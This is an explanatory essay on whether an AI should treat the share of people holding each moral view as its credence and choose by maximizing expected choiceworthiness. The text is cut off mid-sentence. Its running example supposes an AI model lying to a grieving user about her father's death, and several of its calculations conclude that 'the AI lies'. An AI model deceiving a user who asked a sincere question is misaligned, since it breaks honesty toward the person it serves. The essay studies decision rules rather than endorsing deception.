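# Treating the distribution of human moral verdicts as credences under moral uncertainty

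## What are moral credences, and what does a set of moral verdicts record?

Moral uncertainty is doubt about what is right that would remain even if one knew all the non-moral facts. Philosophers have worked out fairly detailed rules for how a single person in such doubt should act. Some researchers in artificial intelligence want to apply those rules to AI systems that must act while serving many people who disagree about right and wrong. They propose that the system treat the share of people who hold each moral view as its own degree of belief in that view, and then choose as a morally uncertain person would. For example, Szabo and Modgil (2026), in *Accounting for Context*, treat degrees of belief in ethical theories as a proxy for the proportions of a group that favour them. Judging this proposal requires knowing what inputs the philosophers' rules need and how much of that input a collection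 of moral judgments can supply.

### Credence and moral doubt

A credence is a degree of belief, written as a number between 0 and 1. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*, a person who is 80% confident that something is true has a credence of 0.8 in it. If several possibilities are mutually exclusive and cover every case, a person's credences in them should be non-negative and sum to 1.

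A moral credence is a credence in a moral claim. In *Moral Uncertainty*, the main book on the subject, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) usually mean credences in complete theories, such as a form of utilitarianism (roughly, the view that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being). But they also allow credences about single considerations, such as whether killing is equivalent to letting die.

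Moral doubt differs from doubt about the facts, though the two are easy to confuse. Tarsney illustrates the difference with two examples in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*. Someone about to stir a white powder into a friend's coffee may wonder whether it is sweetener or arsenic, which a chemist could settle. Someone considering a white lie about a friend's new haircut may know exactly how the haircut looks, how the friend would take the truth and whether he would ever find out, and still not know whether the lie is permissible.

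### A lie or the truth

Suppose a user asks an AI assistant whether her father would have lived if she had taken him to hospital a day earlier. The assistant has the medical records, and the answer is yes. It can lie to comfort her or tell her the truth, which would hurt her. To keep factual doubt out of the case, suppose also that she would never discover the lie and that the answer would affect nothing else.

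The example involves two moral views. On the comfort view, sparing her pointless pain is what matters here, and the lie is better than the truth by 1 unit. On the honesty view, deceiving someone who has asked a sincere question is a serious wrong, and the lie is worse than the truth by 5 units. Both numbers are made up. The units measure choiceworthiness, which MacAskill and his co-authors define as the strength of the reasons for choosing an option. A view's stakes are the size of the difference in choiceworthiness between the options on that view.

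Now put a doubtful person in the assistant's place, with credence 0.6 in the comfort view and 0.4 in the honesty view. What should this person do? The answer that MacAskill and colleagues defend is to maximize expected choiceworthiness, or MEC for short: choose the option whose choiceworthiness, averaged over the views and weighted by credence, is highest. Makins (2025), in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, writes the rule out as a sum, which for an option A and views T₁ to Tₙ comes to

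EC(A) = P(T₁) × CW₁(A) + P(T₂) × CW₂(A) + … + P(Tₙ) × CWₙ(A)

where P(T₁) is the person's credence in the first view and CW₁(A) is the choiceworthiness of A on that view. If the truth scores zero on both views, the lie scores

EC(lie) = 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−5) = 0.6 − 2.0 = −1.4

So the person should tell the truth, even though they think the lie is more likely to be right. Giving the truth a score of zero does not affect this result, because only differences within a view count. Adding 10 to both options' scores on the comfort view would raise both totals by 6 and leave the gap between them unchanged.

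If p is the person's credence in the comfort view, the lie has the higher expected value when p × 1 − (1 − p) × 5 > 0, which means p > 5/6, or about 0.83. At a credence of 0.8 the lie is worse by 0.2, and at 0.9 it is better by 0.4. More generally, an option that is better by g on one view and worse by h on the other has the higher expected value only when credence in the first view exceeds h/(g + h). When the stakes are equal, the threshold is one half, so the more credible view determines the choice. If the 5 were 5,000, the threshold would be above 0.999, so a view with very low credence could determine the choice, a problem philosophers call fanaticism.

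A less artificial case from Makins has the same structure. A lottery winner is torn between giving money to an effective malaria charity and giving it to close relatives. The winner has credence 0.4 in an impartial view, on which the charity scores 1,000 and the family 10, and credence 0.6 in a view that favours one's nearest and dearest, on which the charity scores 40 and the family 60. The charity's expected choiceworthiness is 424 and the family's is 40. The less likely view determines the ranking because much more is at stake on it.

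### Why not follow the most credible view?

A simpler rule, called My Favorite Theory, is to do what is right according to the view one finds most credible. With credences of 0.6 and 0.4, the person would tell the lie.

My Favorite Theory ignores how much is at stake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* gives the example of someone who has 49% credence that the members of some animal species have moral standing, and who can do a human being a very slight favour by inflicting massive harm on those animals. My Favorite Theory gives the 49% credence no weight, which seems reckless.

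My Favorite Theory also depends on how one counts views. MacAskill and colleagues show this by splitting utilitarianism in two, and the comfort view in the lie example can be split the same way. Suppose the person notices that it comes in two versions, which disagree about some remote case but agree completely about this one, and gives each version a credence of 0.3. Honesty, at 0.4, is now the favourite, so under the rule the person should switch from lying to telling the truth, although nothing they believe about lying has changed. Under MEC the split makes no difference, since 0.3 + 0.3 − 2.0 is still −1.4. Johan Gustafsson, who defended My Favorite Theory with Olle Torpman in 2014, has since given it up for another reason. It can lead a person through a series of choices that is worse in expectation than some available alternative on every view they find at all credible.

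There is also a positive argument for MEC. When people are unsure of the facts, the standard advice is to weigh the value of each possible outcome by its probability. MacAskill and Ord (2018), in *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?*, ask why moral uncertainty should be treated differently. Even if basic moral truths are necessary truths, it can make sense to assign them probabilities. The thousandth digit of π is also necessarily whatever it is, but someone who has not worked it out should still be willing to pay $1 for a bet that returns $10 if the digit is a 7.

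In their other example, Sophie is deciding what to order for dinner. She is certain that she ought not to eat an animal that is a person, but unsure whether chickens are persons. She cannot tell whether her doubt is about what chickens experience, which is a factual question, or about what it takes to be a person, which is a moral one. If the two kinds of doubt called for different rules, she might have to work hard to find out which kind she had before she could order, which would be very odd.

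Brian Weatherson, Elizabeth Harman and Brian Hedden hold that what a person ought to do depends on the true moral principles and on that person's beliefs about non-moral matters, not on their moral doubts. If the honesty view is true, the person ought to tell the truth, whatever their credences. This position is coherent, but it is of little use to someone who has to answer the grieving daughter now and does not know which view is true.

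### What MEC takes for granted

Besides credences, MEC requires scores for the options under each moral view. These scores must be on an interval scale, such as temperature in Celsius, so that the gap between two options can be meaningfully described as twice the gap between two others. The zero point and the size of the unit are arbitrary, so multiplying all of a view's scores by the same positive number, or adding the same constant to each, gives scores that represent the view equally well.

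The views' scores also have to be comparable. In the example, it must be meaningful to say that the difference between lying and telling the truth is five times as large on the honesty view as on the comfort view. Otherwise, the recommendation depends on an arbitrary choice of unit. Multiplying the comfort view's scores by 10 changes nothing within that view, but the lie's total becomes 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 5 = 4, so the person should now lie. Makins calls this the Scale Problem and concludes that a rule whose answer depends on the choice of scale gives no recommendation. MacAskill and Ord accept that MEC does not apply where the scores are missing or cannot be compared between views.

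Both conditions are hard to meet. Some moral codes don't quantify wrongness at all. Makins points out that the Ten Commandments contain no measure of how much worse it is to covet than to break the Sabbath. Tarsney observes that Kantian ethics, which tests acts against universal duties, does not naturally assign finite degrees of wrongness that one could multiply by a probability. A Kantian who thinks lying is absolutely forbidden would not accept "5 units worse" as a description of that view.

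When moral views do assign numbers to options, philosophers have suggested several ways to put those numbers on a common scale. One is to match the units of two views on something both value, such as welfare, but this offers little help in comparing a utilitarian view with a Kantian one. Another is to rescale each view's scores so that their variance over all possible options is equal, but this requires a way to weight infinitely many options, and no weighting is obviously right. For views that only rank options, MacAskill and colleagues use voting rules instead. Using 1 and 5 in the example is therefore a generous assumption, but MEC cannot be applied without it.

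### What a verdict leaves out

A person who applies MEC can at least introspect about their credences and the stakes, but someone who builds an AI from other people's moral judgments has only what those people recorded. In this report, each of those people is a rater, and a rater's recorded judgment on one case is a verdict.

The Moral Dilemma Dataset, assembled by Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, is a fairly rich example. Its cases come from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and strangers judge whether they behaved badly. It has 1,618 dilemmas and 51,776 verdicts, an average of 32 per dilemma. Each verdict is either "acceptable" or "unacceptable" and comes with a written reason, and for each dilemma the researchers compute the share of raters on either side. Most earlier work on the forum kept less, typically only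 one label per dilemma, that of the majority or of the most popular comment. However, Russo and colleagues drop comments labelled "not enough information", which is about the only label forum users can choose to express doubt, and it covers only doubt about the facts.

So the verdicts don't record how confident people were. In *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments*, Chen, Shin and colleagues (2026) had to infer how sure the forum's users were by having a language model grade how certain each commenter sounded. Its grades agreed reasonably well with those of expert annotators, but how certain a person sounds on Reddit is only a rough indication of their credence.

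The same researchers then gave 2,159 survey participants dilemmas from the forum and asked for a confidence rating with each verdict. Participants reported less than full confidence in 1,924 of the 4,318 initial verdicts (45%). A record of the verdicts alone would omit this uncertainty. One also can't infer confidence from the share of people who gave each verdict. On the forum, a large majority was usually more certain than the minority, but when the split was nearly even, either side could be more certain.

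Suppose the person with credences of 0.6 and 0.4 is now a rater. This rater would answer "right" when asked whether the lie is more likely right than wrong, but "tell the truth" when asked what the assistant should do, if they reason by MEC. The same credences therefore produce opposite verdicts depending on how the question is worded. Another rater, who is certain of the honesty view, would also answer "tell the truth" to the second question, and the two recorded answers would be identical.

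The reasons for a verdict are usually missing too. They matter because MEC assigns credences to moral views, whereas a verdict is only about a case. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) had three people annotate each of 500 short moral cases with a verdict and the grounds for it. Pairs of annotators agreed on the verdict 88% of the time. For everyday cases that they judged wrong, annotators also picked the principles at stake from a list of ten, such as harm, promise-keeping and respect. The overlap between their picks (the principles both picked, divided by those either picked) averaged only 0.42. Some of that gap is expected, because two people choosing freely from ten principles will match less often than two people choosing between "wrong" and "not wrong". The low overlap still shows that people often reach the same verdict for different reasons.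 A rater might condemn the lie to the daughter because they hold the honesty view and think lying is wrong in itself, or they might hold the comfort view and condemn it because she would probably find out.

A bare "wrong" doesn't record anything like the stakes of 1 and 5, because a rater would use the same word whether they thought the lie was a small lapse or a betrayal. Some datasets capture some gradation. In *MM-SCALE* (2026), annotators look at an image with a short scenario and rate its moral acceptability from 1 to 5. But one annotator's step from 2 to 3 may not be the same size as another's, and MEC would need to compare them. A 3 could also come from someone who is sure that the act is mildly wrong, or from someone who has no idea whether it is fine or terrible.

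## How would an AI turn verdicts into credences, and why do some propose it?

Take the lie to the grieving daughter again, and replace the doubtful person with 100 raters, 60 of whom hold the comfort view and 40 the honesty view. None of them need be in any doubt. An AI that follows the proposal uses the shares as its credences, so

EC(lie) = 60/100 × 1 + 40/100 × (−5) = 0.6 − 2.0 = −1.4

The AI reaches the same figure as the doubtful person and tells the truth for the same reason. A majority vote would favor the lie, 60 to 40.

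The two calculations match because shares, like credences, are non-negative numbers that sum to 1, so any rule that accepts credences can also take shares as inputs. Much of the proposal's appeal is that a designer facing a crowd that disagrees can use the rules philosophers worked out for one person in doubt. Philosophers have also used the resemblance in the other direction. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord 2021) describes a single doubtful person as a parliament, to which each moral view sends delegates in proportion to the person's credence in it.

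But the match is only formal. The shares of a household budget also sum to 1, and nobody treats them as probabilities. Using the share of raters who hold a moral view as a credence in that view requires an argument, as well as a procedure for turning verdicts into a list of views with shares.

### From verdicts to a decision

An AI would collect verdicts, group them into moral views, take each view's share as its credence, assign choiceworthiness, and apply a decision rule. In *Computer Says I Don't Know*, Martinho, Kroesen and Chorus (2021) carried out all five steps on real data. They redefine the credence of a moral theory as the share of the population that adheres to it, which is also the probability that a randomly chosen person does.

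Their raters were 99 Dutch car commuters, who each said whether they supported or opposed 16 hypothetical transport schemes, giving 1,584 answers. Every scheme raised or lowered vehicle tax by 300 euros a year, commuting time by 20 minutes a day, serious injuries by 100 a year and road deaths by 5 a year.

**Collecting verdicts.** The designer decides whom to ask and what to ask them. *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* (Baum and Slavkovik, 2025) treats these as moral choices, which a designer cannot avoid by handing the moral question to a crowd. The Dutch study surveyed car commuters, so it left out cyclists and pedestrians who don't drive, although they also die on the roads. The question matters too, since people may support a scheme because it suits them and not because they think it right. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (Ecoffet and Lehman, 2020)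 suggests surveying the relevant stakeholders. Kyle Bogosian, who adapted MacAskill's account of moral uncertainty to machines in 2017, suggested using the rates at which philosophers endorse each moral theory as one option, though there is no reason to expect the same rates among car commuters. *Towards Theory-based Moral AI* (Takeshita, Rzepka and Araki, 2023) takes the philosophers' rates from a survey of the profession: 32% for consequentialism (which judges acts by their results), 31% for deontology (which judges them by rules and duties) and 37% for virtue ethics (which asks what a person of good character would do).

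A designer can group raters into moral views by hand, using their stated reasons, or let a statistical model find the groups. Martinho and colleagues used a latent class model, which assumes that the population contains a few hidden groups, each with its own weights for tax, time, injuries and deaths. It estimates the group sizes and weights that make the recorded answers most likely, but the researchers had to choose the number of groups. A standard criterion that rewards fit and penalizes complexity kept improving up to four groups, the most they tried. They chose three because more would have been hard to interpret and added little to the fit. About 14% of commuters cared only about lower tax, 65% wanted improvements on everything and especially fewer injuries, and 22% cared mostly about time. The researchers treat these weights as moral preferences because the trade-offs affect human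 well-being, but this is less convincing for the first group, whose members may simply want to pay less.

The designer can mostly just count the share of raters who hold each view and use it as the credence in that view, but has to decide what to do with raters who answer "don't know", and whether someone who leans towards a view counts fully or only partly for it.

**Assigning choiceworthiness.** A verdict alone doesn't include how much is at stake, so the designer must ask raters for the stakes, take them from a moral theory, or infer them from choices. Martinho and colleagues inferred them from choices, using a model in which a group's score for a scheme is a constant plus the sum of the scheme's four consequences, each multiplied by the group's weight for it.

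Their estimates contain a real counterpart to the lie example. Consider two of the 16 schemes, both of which raise road deaths. One lowers tax and travel time but raises serious injuries, and the other does the opposite on all three. The 65% group prefers the scheme with fewer injuries by 1.25 units. The tax group prefers the cheaper, faster scheme by 4.94 units and the time group prefers it by 3.99. Weighting these gaps by the groups' shares gives

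0.14 × 4.94 + 0.22 × 3.99 − 0.65 × 1.25 ≈ 0.76

in favour of the cheaper, faster scheme. An AI using these numbers would overrule almost two thirds of the population and accept more serious injuries.

That result is reliable only if a unit means the same thing in each group, and here it may not. The model assumes that random errors are equally large in every group's choices, so a group whose members choose more consistently gets larger weights. Apparently higher stakes may therefore partly reflect greater consistency. A more basic difficulty, raised by Côté (2023) in *There Is No Such Thing as Expected Moral Choice-Worthiness*, is that expected choiceworthiness is undefined on some very minimal definitions of a moral theory. A designer who uses it must therefore assume that moral views have more numerical structure than those definitions provide.

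**Applying a decision rule.** MEC is the obvious candidate, but it needs comparable scores. Bogosian's version, as Takeshita and colleagues set it out, is meant for a mixture of views. It first merges all views with comparable scores into a single view, which gives each option the credence-weighted average of their scores. For a view that only ranks options, it scores each option by the number of options below it minus the number above it, a form of the Borda count. It then divides each view's scores by their standard deviation, a measure of their spread, so that no view gains influence merely because its numbers are large. Finally, it multiplies each view's scores by its credence and adds up the results for each option.

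Bogosian wanted the standard deviation to come from a broad, representative set of actions, so that one case could count as trivial and another as grave on the same view. Takeshita and colleagues thought such a set too hard to choose and used only the options at hand. With two options, the resulting scores no longer reflect the stakes. On the comfort view the lie scores 1 and the truth 0, with a standard deviation of 0.5, so the lie's score becomes 2. On the honesty view the lie scores −5 and the truth 0, with a standard deviation of 2.5, so the lie's score becomes −2. The total for the lie is then 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 2 = 0.4, and the AI lies. If the designer had judged the two views comparable, the merging step would have combined them first, the lie would have scored −1.4, and the AI would have told the truth. The answer to the daughter therefore depends on a seemingly technical judgment about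 whether the views share a scale.

Other rules need not pick a single winner. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025) develop a bargaining approach to charitable giving that divides the money between causes in proportion to the donor's credences in the views that recommend them. This is attractive for a budget but little help with a yes-or-no question.

### Coarser and finer groups

Grouping deserves more attention than the other steps, because the same raters can yield different shares and a different decision.

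Suppose the designer knows only that 40 of the 100 raters said "tell the truth", and puts all 40 under the honesty view. The designer then reads their reasons and finds that 30 of them actually hold the comfort view. They chose the truth only because they assumed that the daughter would find out about the lie and be hurt more. In the case as described she never will. If the designer regroups the raters by the view they hold, the comfort view's share rises to 0.9 and

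EC(lie) = 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−5) = 0.4

so the AI should lie. Nobody has changed their mind. Grouping by reasons is better in principle, but it is only possible where the raters gave their reasons.

Splitting a view more finely does not have to matter. Go back to the original 40 honesty raters, and suppose that they differ in how strict they are. Thirty consider the lie worse than the truth by 1 unit, and ten consider it worse by 17. Their average is (30 × 1 + 10 × 17)/40 = 5, the figure used so far. Treating them as two views gives

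EC(lie) = 0.6 × 1 − 0.3 × 1 − 0.1 × 17 = −1.4

which is the same answer as before. MEC is indifferent to splitting and merging as long as the score of the merged view is the average of its parts, weighted by their shares.

In practice, a designer may naturally describe the honesty view by its typical holder's score, which here is 1, instead of the average. The lie then scores 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.2, and the AI lies. This coarse grouping leaves out the scores of the ten strict raters, which had decided the outcome. Whether they should decide it is a separate question, but a designer should not settle it by accident when choosing labels.

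How often this matters depends on the data. Martinho and colleagues compared an AI that used one set of weights for the whole population with one that used separate weights for each of their three groups. The two AIs ranked the original 16 schemes identically. Across 5,000 random pairs of schemes, they disagreed about which was better in 85 (1.7%), and both AIs scored the schemes in those pairs closely. Moral views that differ over absolute prohibitions could diverge far more than groups that differ in four weights on transport policy.

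### A firefighting robot and the limits of simplified cases

Even an accurately measured share of verdicts describes only the case the raters judged. Szabo and Modgil worry that researchers collect moral preferences from simplified dilemmas, such as whether to divert a runaway trolley from five people towards one, and then apply them in messier settings. They propose adjusting the credences to the setting.

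Their example is FROBO, a small firefighting robot in a burning hospital, in a country under military blockade. Two rooms are on fire and FROBO can deal with only one. The first contains insulin that many diabetics will need if the blockade continues, and the second contains an unconscious patient who will die without help. Utilitarianism favours saving the insulin if the blockade is going to last, but FROBO has too little time and computing power to predict this reliably. A deontological rule to fight fires where someone is in immediate danger favours saving the patient and requires no forecast. Szabo and Modgil conclude that the rule should take precedence here even if most people prefer utilitarianism.

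In the model, FROBO starts with credences of 0.6 in utilitarianism and 0.4 in deontology. Each pairing of a theory with an action also has a contextual factor, above 0 and up to 1, for how well the theory can evaluate that action in the circumstances. The factor for utilitarianism and the left room is 0.1, because that evaluation depends on the poor forecast. The other three factors are 1.

The model can apply the factors in two ways. *Prod* multiplies the starting credence by the factors, then rescales the results to sum to 1. For the left room, this gives 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06 for utilitarianism and 1 × 0.4 = 0.4 for deontology, or about 0.13 and 0.87 after rescaling. *Mini* takes the smallest of the starting credence and the factors, then rescales. This gives 0.1 and 0.4, or 0.2 and 0.8 after rescaling. *Mini* is more cautious because a high factor cannot make up for a low one. For the right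 room, both methods leave the credences at 0.6 and 0.4, so each action has its own set of credences.

Szabo and Modgil then suppose that utilitarianism scores the left room 1 and the right room 0, while deontology scores them 0 and 3. Using *mini*, the left room's expected choiceworthiness is 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 and the right room's is 0.4 × 3 = 1.2, so FROBO goes to the patient. FROBO would make the same choice with the original credences, which give the left room 0.6 and the right room 1.2, because the stakes are higher on the deontological view.

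The adjustment does change the decision in a second version. Here the two theories are act utilitarianism, which evaluates each action by its consequences, and two-level utilitarianism, which follows established rules where it has them and calculates consequences where it doesn't. FROBO's computing power is now so limited that none of its forecasts are reliable. The only evaluation that escapes the problem is the two-level theory's evaluation of the right room, which rests on a rule to save lives. Applying *prod* gives these numbers:

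| | Credence for left room | Score of left room | Credence for right room | Score of right room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism | 0.6 | 1 | 0.13 | 0 |
| Two-level utilitarianism | 0.4 | 4 | 0.87 | 3 |
| Expected choiceworthiness | | 2.2 | | 2.61 |

Both theories rate the left room 1 unit higher, yet FROBO goes right. This violates the weak Pareto principle, which requires the overall ranking to place one option above another whenever every theory does. Szabo and Modgil prove that MEC can violate it with either adjustment. The same holds for any decision rule and adjustment that together leave the context enough freedom to change the credences separately for each action.

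They regard this as a variation on Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every group reverses in the combined data. In their account of admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, women had higher admission rates than men in each department but a lower rate overall, because more women applied to departments that admitted few people. Similarly, with FROBO, the left room's total depends mostly on the theory that gives low scores, and the right room's mostly on the theory that gives high ones. They therefore think the violation shows what a method misses when it ignores context, and they don't consider it a defect.

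The comparison explains the arithmetic, but it doesn't justify sending FROBO to the right room. A theory's zero point is arbitrary, so we can subtract 3 from both of the two-level theory's scores, which makes them 1 for the left room and 0 for the right. The left room's total becomes 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 1 = 1, the right room's becomes 0, and FROBO goes left. If the credences were the same for every action, such a shift would change both totals by the same amount, and MEC could never overrule a preference that all the theories share.

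The trouble comes from using the same credences to express both moral and factual doubt. FROBO's poor forecast is a reason to doubt how much good the insulin would do, not a reason to doubt that utilitarianism is true, still less to doubt it more when looking at one room than at the other. A designer can account for factual doubt about the blockade by averaging the left room's score over the ways the blockade might go. Szabo and Modgil don't claim that people adjust their credences in either of these two ways, or that they should.

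Their warning about simplified dilemmas holds despite this objection. In one of their cases, raters judge that a self-driving car in a tunnel should swerve into the wall, probably killing its passenger, rather than hit three pedestrians. When the car actually meets this situation, the tunnel is wide enough for it to scrape along the wall, risking injury to the passenger and one pedestrian. The raters never considered that option, so their verdicts don't show how they would compare it with the others.

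The lie to the daughter has the same weakness. Sixty of 100 raters may accept it when told that she will never find out, but an AI talking to her can't be sure of that. If some of the 60 hold the comfort view, the AI can apply that view to the riskier case and reach a different answer. If they accept the lie for another reason that depends on secrecy, the 60% figure is a poor guide to the real case. So a designer should ask raters about cases close to those the AI will meet, and ask for their reasons. Szabo and Modgil suggest eliciting these reasons through dialogue, partly because people are unlikely to feel confident about dilemmas they have never faced.

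### The argument

The people who developed these methods had different aims. Bogosian argued that designers should make machines uncertain about morality because moral theorists disagree so widely. According to Takeshita and colleagues, he reasoned that moral disagreement makes it harder for engineers, policymakers and philosophers to cooperate, and that a machine relying on only one of so many competing theories is statistically unlikely to judge correctly. Neither reason requires surveying the public, and he suggested philosophers' endorsement rates as only one way to set the credences. Martinho and colleagues go further and tie credences to population shares, as do Szabo and Modgil, who allow that credences can instead express one individual's confidence.

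Put together, their reasons suggest the following argument:

1. Nobody can show which moral view is right, so an AI should not act as if it were certain of one. (Caution)
2. The fact that a person accepts a moral view is some evidence that the view is right. (Evidence)
3. Without a reason to trust some raters more than others, a view's share of raters is a reasonable estimate of the probability that it is right. (Evidence)
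4. An AI that serves many people should not simply impose its designer's morality, and counting every rater equally avoids this. (Fairness)
5. An agent that is unsure what is right should consider how much is at stake on each view as well as how likely the view is. (Caution)
6. Therefore, an AI should use each view's share of raters as its credence in that view, and choose by MEC.

The argument also assumes that the designer can find scores for the views and put them on a common scale.

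Caution alone does not justify using the shares as credences. An AI with a credence of 0.5 in each view would also avoid false certainty, consider the stakes and tell the daughter the truth, since 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 5 = −2. The justification for using 0.6 and 0.4 in particular has to come from the claims about evidence or the claim about fairness.

Using people's verdicts as evidence is different from seeking a fair compromise between them. Robinson (2023), in *Moral disagreement and artificial intelligence*, illustrates the difference with two everyday disagreements. In the first, Alice thinks the cinema is open and Bob thinks it is closed. An AI with no other information might use their beliefs as evidence and assign a probability of 0.5 to each possibility. If it already knows that the cinema is closed, it has no reason to give Alice's belief any weight. In the second, Carla and Dan are planning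 a holiday, and she wants to ski while he wants to snorkel. The AI has no fact to discover about which is better, so it should look for a fair compromise. Robinson argues that moral disagreement is especially challenging because it isn't obvious whether the AI should treat people's views as evidence, seek a compromise, or apply some moral theory directly.

The same test applies to the 100 raters. Suppose the AI learned that the honesty view was correct. The verdicts of the 60 who favored comfort would no longer matter if the shares were only evidence, but those raters would still be entitled to a say if the shares were meant to treat people fairly.

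Fairness also fits poorly with MEC as a reason for counting everyone equally. An AI that does so under MEC lets 40 raters overrule 60, and in the transport example it lets two smaller groups overrule the 65% who most want fewer injuries. Someone who believes that the minority view might be true, and that ignoring it could be a grave mistake, has much more reason to accept this than someone who only wants everyone to have an equal say.

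In *Ethics and Artificial Intelligence*, their introduction to the journal issue that carried Bogosian's paper, Boddington, Millican and Wooldridge notice a similar shift in his approach. It appears to assume that one moral theory is correct and that each existing theory has some probability of being it, which many moral theorists would dispute. Yet when Bogosian asks whether a method of deciding between theories is fair, the task seems to have changed from finding the best moral answer to the political one of adjudicating between the people who hold the theories.

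Boddington and colleagues also object that Bogosian's proposal leads to a regress, because people who disagree about morality will also disagree about the credences, and then about how to settle that disagreement. Bogosian accepts that a machine will make some errors as a result, but sees no alternative. Boddington and colleagues reply that keeping a human involved in the decision is a familiar alternative. That would be easy for the transport schemes, since a government has months to decide. FROBO may have only seconds, and a human who took over would still have to choose between the patient and the insulin.

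## Is disagreement between people evidence about what is right?

The proposal depends on the claim that a person's acceptance of a moral view is some evidence that the view is right. If the claim is false, an AI that knows the raters split 60 to 40 over the lie to the daughter can't infer anything from the split about whether it may tell the lie. Philosophers of moral uncertainty haven't settled whether the claim is true. MacAskill and colleagues mention widespread disagreement as a reason moral uncertainty is so common, but they mostly leave aside how far people should revise their moral beliefs when they learn that others disagree. Philosophers discuss that question in a separate debate about disagreement between peers.

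### When equals disagree

In *Reflection and Disagreement*, Elga (2006) asks you to imagine watching a horse race with a friend you count as a peer, meaning that before the race you think you are equally likely to be mistaken if you disagree about the result. When the horses finish, you feel sure that A came first, while your friend feels just as sure that it was B. Elga argues that you should now think each of you is equally likely to be right, a position he calls the equal weight view.

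Suppose instead that you could reasonably stay 70% confident in your own verdict. You would then have some evidence that you are the better judge. After 100 such disagreements, without ever seeing a photograph of a finish, you would expect to have been right about 70 times and be almost certain that you judge races better than your friend. But you would only have compared her verdicts with yours and marked most of hers wrong. Elga considers this absurd even if you are the better judge, because the comparison gives you no evidence of it.

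Equal weight doesn't always mean a credence of one half. In Elga's full statement, your credence that you are right should equal the credence you would have had before thinking the question through, given what you later learn about the circumstances. In an example he borrows from David Christensen, who also defends this approach, you and a friend split the bill for a modest dinner. You calculate $28 each and your friend calculates $280. Beforehand, you would have expected to be right in any disagreement where your friend's answer looked absurd, so you can stay confident.

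Other philosophers allow people to stand firm more often. On the extra weight view, your own assessment counts for more because it is yours. On the right-reasons view, which Elga finds in earlier work by Thomas Kelly, whoever assessed the evidence correctly may keep their conclusion. Kelly (2010) argues in *Peer disagreement and higher‐order evidence* that a reasonable response depends on both the original evidence and what other people think of it. The equal weight view also faces a problem. Weatherson (2013) points out in *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise* that not everyone believes the view, so those who do would have to become less confident in it.

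These replies help people who already have an opinion. An AI that has only counted verdicts has no assessment of its own to favor, and it can't have weighed the moral evidence correctly because it hasn't weighed any. It has to decide how far to trust the raters.

### Who counts as a moral peer?

Elga argues that the equal weight view doesn't require people to give up nearly every controversial opinion, even though intelligent and well-informed people disagree about all of them, because people rarely have good reason to count their moral opponents as peers. His example is Ann and Beth, friends from opposite ends of the political spectrum who disagree about abortion. They have also argued about whether humans have souls and whether doctors may withhold treatment from some terminally ill infants, and Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of those questions too. So even if Ann sets aside her reasoning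 about abortion, she doesn't expect Beth to be as reliable as she is. If Ann also set aside her reasoning about all these related questions, too little of her moral outlook would remain for her to judge Beth's reliability at all. Reliability is easier to judge in arithmetic, where Ann could assess a friend's answer to one multiplication by the friend's record on others.

Vavova (2014), in *Moral Disagreement and Moral Skepticism*, argues that disagreement with a friend who shares all your moral views except on abortion should trouble you more than disagreement with a homicidal sociopath who shares none of them. She relies on a principle called Independence, under which you may not use your belief about a disputed claim, or your reasons for it, to judge how reliable your opponent is about that claim. The principle stops people from dismissing everyone who disagrees with them. But the deeper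 a disagreement goes, the more both sides have to set aside, and the less they have left to show that they are peers.

Ann can ignore Beth because Ann has moral views of her own. An AI with only a list of verdicts is closer to an outsider Vavova describes, who knows that two people are human and have radically different worldviews, but not what those worldviews are. Vavova says the outsider should be "not at all" confident that the two are equally likely to be right about anything.

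This is a problem for the step in the argument from shares to credences that treats raters as equally trustworthy when there is no reason to prefer some of them. Having no reason to rank the raters isn't a reason to think they are equally reliable, or reliable at all. A rater's acceptance of a view is evidence for it only if raters are more likely to accept the view when it is right than when it is wrong. If the AI thought the raters were as likely to be worse than chance as better than chance, a 60–40 split should leave its initial credence, perhaps 0.5, unchanged.

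It is hard to show that people are better than chance on controversial moral questions. Sarah McGrath made the best-known argument about this difficulty in 2008, and Cosker-Rowland (2019) sets it out in detail in *Companions in Guilt Arguments in the Epistemology of Moral Disagreement*. We can identify expert weather forecasters by comparing their past forecasts with the weather, but we have no uncontested moral facts with which to score philosophers or priests on controversial issues. McGrath concludes that our controversial moral beliefs don't amount to knowledge, although she exempts beliefs on which there is wide consensus. A designer could test raters on easy cases, such as whether it is wrong to torture someone for fun, but nearly everyone would pass, and passing would be weak evidence of reliability on hard cases.

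McGrath's argument relies on the premise that we have no more reason to suspect error in our opponents than in ourselves. In *McGrath on Moral Knowledge*, King (2011) replies that she does not adequately support this premise and that there is good reason to think it false. According to Sherman (2014), in *Moral Disagreement and Epistemic Advantages*, McGrath then accepted one of King's examples, in which abolitionists had good reason to think themselves better placed than their opponents because financial interests in the slave trade had skewed their opponents' moral judgment. So we can sometimes recognize that one moral judge is unreliable without being able to confirm that another is reliable.

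Sherman also shows that treating everyone as a moral peer is less modest than it sounds. Going by a 2014 Gallup poll of Americans, someone who did this would roughly suspend judgment about abortion and physician-assisted suicide, where opinion was most divided, but would become highly confident that human cloning is wrong, because a large majority thought so. Sherman, who tentatively sees nothing inherently wrong with cloning, would have to firmly believe the opposite.

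### What an AI can learn only through people

Robinson suggests that disagreement might give an AI grounds for moral uncertainty even if it gives humans none, which would help the proposal whichever side is right about peer disagreement. One might hold that humans have better access to moral truth, while an AI's access must be more indirect, through the evidence people provide. Suppose one of 100 raters has thought hard about deception and is rightly certain of the honesty view. She may be entitled to her certainty, but an AI that has only the 100 verdicts can't adopt it, because raters on the other side may be just as sure.

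Indirect access justifies some uncertainty, but the proposal also has the AI defer completely to the shares. Elga's term for this kind of deference is treating an adviser as an expert. In the case of the weather, it means that

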